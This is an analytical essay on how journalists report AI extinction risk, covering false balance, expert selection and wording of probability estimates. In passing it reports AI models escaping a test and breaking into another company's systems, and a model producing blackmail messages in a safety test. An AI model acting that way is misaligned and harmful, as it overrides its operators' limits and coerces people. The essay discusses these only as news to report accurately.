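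Safety advocates pay for online content too. The Future of Life Institute's Digital Media Accelerator gives grants to creators who raise awareness of AI risks. Creators who apply for a grant to make videos about something that worries them are different from those who read out an agency's script, but viewers who don't know about the payment can't tell the two apart.

These campaigns reach the news when reporters treat them as ordinary sources. Pixel Envy criticises a New York Post article that quoted the director of Build American AI on the "huge ecosystem" promoting "AI doomerism". The article described at length who funds safety groups but did not mention who funds Build American AI. A reporter looking for the public's view may also find the half a million names on the supporter list harder to ignore than an opinion poll, although the poll sampled the whole public and the list contains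 people who clicked on an advertisement.

### When both sides complain

An editor who publishes anything about AI danger can expect complaints from people who think it too alarmed and people who think it too calm. Complaints from both sides are weak evidence that the report was about right, because people with strong opinions tend to see the same report as biased against their own side. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect.

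In a classic 1985 study, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed Stanford students the same American television reports about the 1982 massacre of Palestinian and Lebanese civilians in Beirut by a militia allied with Israel. Pro-Israeli students thought the reports were biased against Israel, and pro-Arab students thought they were biased in its favour. Each group noticed more that was unfavourable to its own side than the other group did, and feared that the reports would turn neutral viewers against that side.

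People can also agree about what a report contains and still disagree about what would have been fair. In a hypothetical article with ten paragraphs of argument about extinction, a safety advocate thinks the evidence justifies giving eight to the warning, and a sceptic thinks it justifies two. Both will complain if the warning gets three, five or seven. Their complaints show that the article falls somewhere in the wide range between what the two critics want, but not where in that range the evidence would put it. If the safety advocate is right, an evenly divided article is wrong, even though both sides complain about it.

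The complaints about AI coverage are compatible with the effect, but they don't test it, because the critics were not all judging the same reports. Karl Bode and Fox News accused the press of spreading panic in September 2026, while *The Case for Journalism on AI* had complained that many outlets dismissed talk of human-level AI as "mere marketing hype". A reader commenting on that post objected that scepticism about rapid progress was a perfectly valid view. The author called this fair pushback and complained instead that most articles either accept a company's claims uncritically or reject them entirely, without giving the best arguments on either side.

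Organisations are also better equipped to complain than individuals. Tani reports that OpenAI has hired experienced political staff from both parties and become more aggressive towards its critics and the press. A data labeller or a wrongly arrested man has no such staff, so an editor who responds to the volume of complaints will hear mostly from organisations. OpenAI's objection to the NBC article deserved an answer because it named a specific fact that readers lacked, and NBC could check that fact whether or not anyone on the other side also complained.

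## What does fair reporting of a disputed risk require?

Readers of a fair report on AI risk should learn roughly how expert opinion is spread, who holds which view, and on what grounds. Giving each side equal time doesn't achieve this, and neither does declaring one side the winner. Coverage of climate change showed how badly equal time can mislead, because journalists gave a well-supported finding and a poorly supported denial the same standing. Media scholars call this mistake false balance.

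### How balance misled readers about the climate

The best-known evidence comes from *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), a study of global warming coverage in four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. Boykoff and Boykoff found 3,543 news stories from 1988 to 2002 and analysed a sample of 636. Of the 340 that dealt with the causes of warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain it. Another 35% mentioned both views but stressed the human contribution, which most closely matched what scientists thought. About 6% mainly cast doubt on the human contribution, and another 6% presented only the case for it.

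In 1988 and 1989, most newspaper stories emphasised the human contribution to climate change. Balanced stories became the norm in 1990, as the subject became more political and a small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople began to appear regularly in the news. Reporters gave doubters more room in the same year that the United Nations' climate panel published its first assessment.

Boykoff and Boykoff also found that, of 367 stories about what to do, 78% gave similar attention to cautious and urgent measures. They counted this as bias too, because scientists generally agreed that governments should act at once. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), a blog post, accepts that false balance was a problem but objects that they confused scientific findings with judgements about what people ought to do. The objection is a good one. Physicists can establish that carbon dioxide warms the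 planet, but whether to tax it also depends on who would pay. Similarly, even if every AI researcher agreed about the risk of extinction, reporters should still present the case against a pause in AI development.

False balance about the causes of climate change has since become rare in large newspapers. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of the 2,662 articles that took a view on the causes, 90% were accurate, about 6% treated human and natural causes as equal, and 4% denied or played down the human role. Several conservative papers were less accurate than the rest. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because the newer sample covers mostly different papers and includes letters and opinion pieces, but these differences could hardly explain a fall from 53% to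 6%. McAllister and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 2004 study, complain that people still cite that study as if it described current coverage.

Broadcasters had the same problem. In 2011 the BBC Trust, which then oversaw the BBC, criticised the corporation for "undue attention to marginal opinion" on climate change, and a 2014 follow-up found that the criticism still applied, according to *A dangerous balancing act*. As late as 2018, a local BBC station invited a Green Party campaigner to debate a climate change denier on whether climate change was real. The campaigner refused, and the station found someone else.

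In Nieman Reports' *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting*, Sharon Dunwoody, a journalism scholar at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, explained sympathetically why reporters quote both sides of a scientific dispute. Few reporters have the time or training to judge which scientist is right, and readers react badly when a reporter tries, so quoting both sides accurately is a sensible substitute. Reporters mean to tell readers that the truth is somewhere in the story, but experiments show that readers take the message to be "no one knows what's true". That is a reasonable conclusion for someone who can't assess the science and has only the reporter's choice of speakers to go on.

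Dunwoody proposed weight-of-evidence reporting. The reporter still quotes people on more than one side, but also tells readers where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies. The reporter has to find out what people qualified to judge the science think, but doesn't have to settle it.

Her example was a story in *Science* from October 2005 about whether melting ice could shut down the Atlantic currents that help keep Europe warm. The reporter, Richard Kerr, quoted scientists who still considered a shutdown a major concern. But he made clear that most experts expected the currents to slow, not collapse, and thought other catastrophes were more likely.

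### How far the comparison with AI goes

Kerr's story is a better model for AI coverage than stories about the causes of warming, because it concerned a possible future disaster that most experts thought unlikely. Reporters who cover AI also face the pressures Dunwoody described, and the evidence on some claims is as one-sided as the evidence that humans contribute to climate change. For example, OpenAI and Hugging Face both confirmed that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. A story that balanced their accounts against someone who thinks chatbots can't do such things would repeat the false balance of earlier climate coverage.

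The comparison with climate reporting fails for extinction risk. Climate reporters could point to agreement among about 97% of the relevant experts and to a long record of temperature measurements. Field found two clusters of opinion among AI researchers, which suggests that they are divided, and they have no earlier cases to measure.

AI researchers also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, so the phrase "most experts" can mislead. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and 58% gave at least that much. One newspaper could report that most AI researchers think AI probably won't wipe out humanity, and another that most of them see at least a 1-in-20 chance of a disaster on that scale. Both reports would be accurate, but the first would reassure readers and the second would alarm them. Reporting how many experts agree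 works for a yes-or-no question, such as whether humans are warming the planet, but for extinction risk readers need to see the range of estimates and how many researchers gave each.

Giving opposing sides equal time distorts coverage of AI differently from coverage of climate change, where it made a small group look large. A debate between someone who thinks extinction from AI is nearly certain and someone who thinks it is a fantasy leaves out the many researchers who consider it improbable but worth guarding against. Nearly half of the researchers who expected AI to turn out well still gave at least a 5% chance to the worst outcome.

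In September 2026, some writers instead treated the dispute as settled. Bode told readers that the press's doomsday story was "not true". That fits the exaggerated version he was attacking, but readers could easily think it also refuted the forecasts about future systems. The Nation called doubters "AI risk deniers" in its headline, a label familiar from arguments about climate change. The label would suit anyone who denied that the summer's break-ins had happened, but not someone who doubts a forecast on which researchers disagree.

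Reporters can avoid both errors by weighing each claim in a story separately. They can state as fact that the break-ins happened, describe the disagreement over whether AI will become harder to control as it improves, and say that nobody has a proven method for estimating the chance of extinction.

### Who counts as an expert?

Before reporters can say where expert opinion lies, they have to decide whose opinion to count. For the causes of climate change, the obvious choice was people who publish climate research. But a claim about AI and extinction can involve computer security, virology, military planning and politics, and nobody has studied them all.

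The linguist Emily Bender thinks reporters have let the AI industry decide who counts as an expert. In September, Prospect quoted her objection to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", with industry insiders getting a respectful hearing and critics being put in the "sceptics box". The word "sceptic" describes people by their conclusion instead of their knowledge, so it can make a professor who has studied language for decades sound less qualified than an "Anthropic researcher".

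The British research that Nielsen cites found that industry supplied almost twice as many sources as universities, which supports the first half of her complaint. But the research dates from 2018, and it didn't measure how respectfully reporters treated those sources.

Bender also noticed that press coverage can become a credential. On their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, she and Hanna went through *AI 2027*, the scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo's team. They found that the website's note on Kokotajlo listed a TIME list of influential people and a New York Times article as qualifications. If reporters treat someone as an expert because other reporters have done so, the press is using its own coverage as evidence of expertise. Dunwoody mentions a study suggesting that press coverage can influence even specialists. Papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the New York Times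 had covered received almost 75% more citations than similar papers it had not covered. Kokotajlo's past work at OpenAI is a better reason to listen to him than his press coverage, though.

The usual reply to Bender is that people who build AI systems know things that outsiders don't. They use models before anyone else does and see which safeguards fail. Outsiders learned whose models had attacked Hugging Face only because OpenAI told them. Even Gary Marcus, who rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone, called Jacob Coxon's account a "disconcerting (and plausible) firsthand perspective" on how people think at two leading companies, though he disagreed with Coxon about timing (Talking Points Memo, *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*).

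Talking Points Memo agrees with Marcus, however, that most insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields they think it will come from. A programmer may be an expert on how a model behaves without knowing how a virus spreads.

Both arguments are sound, and together they suggest choosing a different expert for each claim.

| Claim | Who is well placed to judge it | What they can't tell you |
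|---|---|---|
| A model got round its restrictions during a test | Engineers and outside evaluators who have seen the records | What a much more capable model would do |
| AI could help someone make a deadlier virus | Virologists, working with people who test AI models | Whether anyone will try |
| AI will put millions of people out of work | Labour economists | How quickly AI will improve |
| There is a 10% chance of extinction | Forecasters with a published record | Whether skill on ordinary questions carries over to this one |

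Geoffrey Hinton suspects that today's AI has some form of awareness, but according to Prospect, very few cognitive scientists agree. His Nobel Prize for work on AI doesn't make him an authority on consciousness, so a reporter who quotes him on the subject should add that few specialists share his view.

Judging sources by their relevant expertise can also count against Bender. In an undated social media thread, Bender dismissed the idea that "synthetic text extruding machines" could lead to an AI that turns on humanity as "unscientific nonsense". As a linguist, Bender is a good person to ask whether a chatbot understands what it writes. But whether a program that produces text can break into a company is a question for security researchers, and it turned out that such a program can.

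Safety advocates reasonably object that a virologist knows what is hard for virologists, but a superintelligence would by definition be better at virology. If reporters accepted that argument completely, no human expert's view could ever count against a warning. Reporters can test the argument by asking the virologist why each step is hard. Some steps may be hard only because nobody has had the right idea yet, and a more intelligent machine might have it. Others may need months of laboratory work, rare materials or tests on living animals, which intelligence alone would not supply.

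### Rewriting one sentence

Many reports in September 2026 contained some version of this sentence: "A researcher says there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years." It gives an event and a period, which is more than most statements of p(doom) do. But readers can't tell who made the estimate, how, whether other experts agree, what the researcher might gain, or whether they could check any of it. A fuller version, written that month, could read:

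> Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. He gave this as a personal estimate and did not explain how extinction would happen. He considers the risk from today's models low. Other groups of experts have given lower median estimates, though for different periods. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power within 100 years was 5%, and four in ten said at least 10%. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records gave a median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and wants a say in how governments regulate AI. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in advance, but companies have already had trouble controlling their systems. In July, OpenAI said its models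 had escaped a test and broken into another company's computers.

Replacing "there is" with "puts the chance at" presents the number as Hubinger's estimate rather than as a fact. The passage also makes clear that the estimate is a judgement, not the result of a calculation. A reporter who could reach him should ask what went into it, for instance how likely he thinks superintelligence is within ten years, and how likely it would then be to kill everyone. Those two estimates would be more useful to readers than the 10% alone, because other experts could say which one they disputed.

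The range of other experts' views is the hardest part to report accurately because no two surveys asked the same question, but one comparison is fairly safe. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median probability of 10% to a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, assuming very rapid progress in AI. Extinction by 2036 would be both worse and sooner, so at least half the panel must consider it no more than 10% likely, even on that assumption. Hubinger is therefore more worried than at least half of those experts.

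The last two sentences of the passage also need care. The break-in is evidence that companies can lose control of a model for a while, but it doesn't support an estimate of 10% over one of 1% or 30%. A reporter who put it directly after the number without explanation would suggest that it did.

A radio bulletin has no room for all this. The shortest fair version might be: "A safety researcher at Anthropic puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10%. It's a personal estimate, and surveys of other experts have given lower figures." This leaves out the company's interests and the evidence, but listeners still learn that the figure is one person's opinion and higher than most.

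### What an annual figure would hide

Some reporters might want to convert the estimate into a yearly risk, because people are used to yearly figures for things like car accidents. If the risk is the same *r* every year, the chance of getting through ten years is (1 − *r*)¹⁰. A 10% risk over the ten years makes that chance 0.90, so *r* = 1 − 0.90^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year. Dividing 10% by ten gives 1%, which is slightly too low because people face each year's risk only if they have survived the years before.

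The calculation is correct, but many safety advocates expect the danger to peak when superintelligence arrives. The table shows three patterns that each add up to 10% over ten years.

| When the risk occurs | Risk in the first year | Risk in the tenth year, if people are still alive | Risk still ahead after five safe years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over ten years | 1.05% | 1.05% | 5.1% |
| Only in the last five years | 0% | 2.1% | 10% |
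| Only in the first five years | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

Someone who read only "about 1% a year" would expect five safe years to roughly halve the danger, but if all the risk comes later, those years would not reduce it.

A yearly figure also hides how uncertain the person is. Suppose a researcher sees a 20% chance that someone will build superintelligence within ten years and a 50% chance that it would then kill everyone. The total risk is 10%, but it combines an 80% chance of no danger from superintelligence in that decade with a 20% chance of extreme danger. In neither case is the risk a steady 1% a year. Hubinger also said "more than" 10%, so 1.05% a year would be a lower bound, although the two decimal places make it look like a measurement.

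### What guides tell journalists

The *KSJ Science Editing Handbook* (2021), from the Knight Science Journalism Fellowship at MIT, advises reporters to cover science as they cover politics or business, by asking tough questions and demanding extraordinary evidence for extraordinary claims. It also warns that people who pose as experts can dazzle reporters with the same jargon and statistics that real experts use. A p(doom) stated to the nearest percentage point could also dazzle reporters, whether or not the speaker intends it to.

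The rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is hard to apply to AI. "AI will kill everyone by 2036" is plainly extraordinary, but "we can't be sure that it won't" is not. Safety advocates would add that the extraordinary claim is that people can build something much cleverer than themselves and stay in charge of it. A reporter can apply the rule fairly only by asking both sides for evidence.

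In her thread, Bender similarly tells reporters not to take the claims of "doomer OR booster" at face value and to resist the urge to be impressed.

Freethink has more detailed advice, from a writer who regards the fear of AI as a panic. It recommends four things:

- explain who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for their work;
- describe what AI can and can't do, instead of choosing between utopia and apocalypse;
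- avoid language that gives AI human motives, such as saying that it "wants" something;
- quote balanced people who offer evidence, instead of the loudest pundits.

This advice is mostly good, but its questions about ideas and money are aimed only at people who give warnings. A reporter who put those questions to safety advocates but not to chipmakers or investors would be helping one side.

It is wise to avoid attributing human motives to AI, but sometimes awkward. A reporter covering Anthropic's blackmail test could write that the model produced messages threatening to reveal an affair, without saying what the model wanted. But safety researchers worry about systems that pursue goals, and a reporter could not explain their argument without the word "goal". It would be better to use the word and explain what it means for a machine.

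Freethink also suggests confronting sources with what they said before. It proposes reminding Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety that he once said China would slow down if America did, and asking whether he still thinks so. Reporters could do the same with anybody. They might ask Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor about their forecast that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. They might also ask Kokotajlo why he agreed to that forecast.

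Outlets that follow the guides to careful coverage may lose some readers, at least in the short run. Freethink cites Guardian journalist Steve Rose, who said in 2023 that an article on AI's worst-case scenarios had attracted five times as many readers as one on the best cases.

### Do readers understand more?

Experiments support the central idea of weight-of-evidence reporting, at least where most experts agree. Megan Imundo and Rapp ran three experiments on climate change. People who read the arguments of someone who rejected the consensus underestimated how much experts agree, even when a consensus view appeared alongside and even when the dissenter had no relevant expertise. Telling readers where the evidence lay removed the effect. Rapp told Northwestern University (2022) that readers use the consensus view if reminded of it.

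Readers seem to need to be told in words where the weight of evidence lies. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people mock television debates about vaccination against an invented disease. In some debates, five guests defended the vaccine and one attacked it; in others, each side had three guests. The extra defenders made no detectable difference to the damage the attack did to viewers' attitudes, but a short warning about false balance before the debate reduced it. The participants in at least the first experiment were psychology students, so other viewers might respond differently. Still, a producer who books more guests from one side can't assume that viewers will understand that the evidence favours that side.

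Those studies relied on a consensus that doesn't exist for AI, so an experiment on an unsettled scientific question is more relevant. *Let's change how we report truth in science journalism* (Dunwoody, 2014) describes an experiment that gave American readers stories about two theories of how the brain recognises faces. One theory had more support among scientists at the time, and half the stories said so at the top. Readers of those stories were more likely to know which theory scientists favoured, which in turn made them more likely to believe it. Reporting the balance of scientific opinion can therefore inform people about an unsettled question. Because it also influences what they believe, a reporter who misjudges that balance will mislead them more than one who doesn't mention it.

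Kohl, Kim and colleagues (2016) found in *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty* that statements about where the weight of evidence lies can reduce some of the uncertainty readers feel when one claim has much better support than another. The uncertainty about extinction risk is real, however, so a good report should leave readers uncertain about it.

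Readers also pay attention to who is disagreeing. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with about 105 to 110 people each. Participants read a scientist's claim and then a critic's objection to it. They trusted the scientist more, and found the claim more believable, when the critic had no expertise in the subject. This is a practical reason to state the expertise of each source on AI, because readers use that information when they have it. But Imundo's results suggest that they don't use it in every judgment, since even an unqualified dissenter lowered their estimate of how far experts agree.

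How a reporter describes uncertainty can also affect trust. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of research, describes an experiment about whether aluminium is linked to Alzheimer's disease. People tended to find sources less credible when the experts were evenly split over whether there was a link than when they all agreed that the matter was uncertain. Other studies in the review had mixed results. In one, people trusted scientists and journalists more when the scientists admitted the limits of their own work, while in another, trust rose when the doubts came from researchers who had not taken part.

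Reporters can present the same facts about AI as a fight ("Experts clash over whether AI will kill us") or as a shared difficulty ("Experts' estimates run from well under 1% to far above 10%, and even Hinton says nobody knows how to make a sensible one"). The second version is more informative. But it would be wrong to exaggerate the agreement, because some safety advocates are confident that the risk is high and some critics are confident that it is negligible.

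Reporters needn't hide disagreement for fear of damaging trust in science. In the German surveys described in *An anchor in troubled times*, about two-thirds of people said that controversies between scientists are helpful because they help the right results prevail. The share who disagreed rose from 5% in September 2019 and April 2020 to 10% in November 2020. The questions were about science in general or the coronavirus, and people might be less patient with a dispute about whether humanity will survive.

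Newcomers to a subject are likely to depend most on how someone presents it. At the Harvard book event on extinction risk, which included a two-sided conversation, 60% of attendees who knew little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 20% lowered it. Only 89 people took part, and the event centred on a book that argues for one side. Still, the result suggests that including an opposing voice doesn't guarantee that an audience will weigh both sides.

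None of these experiments tested news reports about AI and extinction, so their lessons apply to such reports only by analogy. In a simple direct test, researchers could give some people the one-sentence version of Hubinger's estimate and others the longer one, then ask whose estimate it was, what period it covered, and whether most experts would give a higher or lower figure. They should also ask how worried people felt. If the longer version made readers better informed without making them calmer or more frightened, an editor could adopt it without taking a side.
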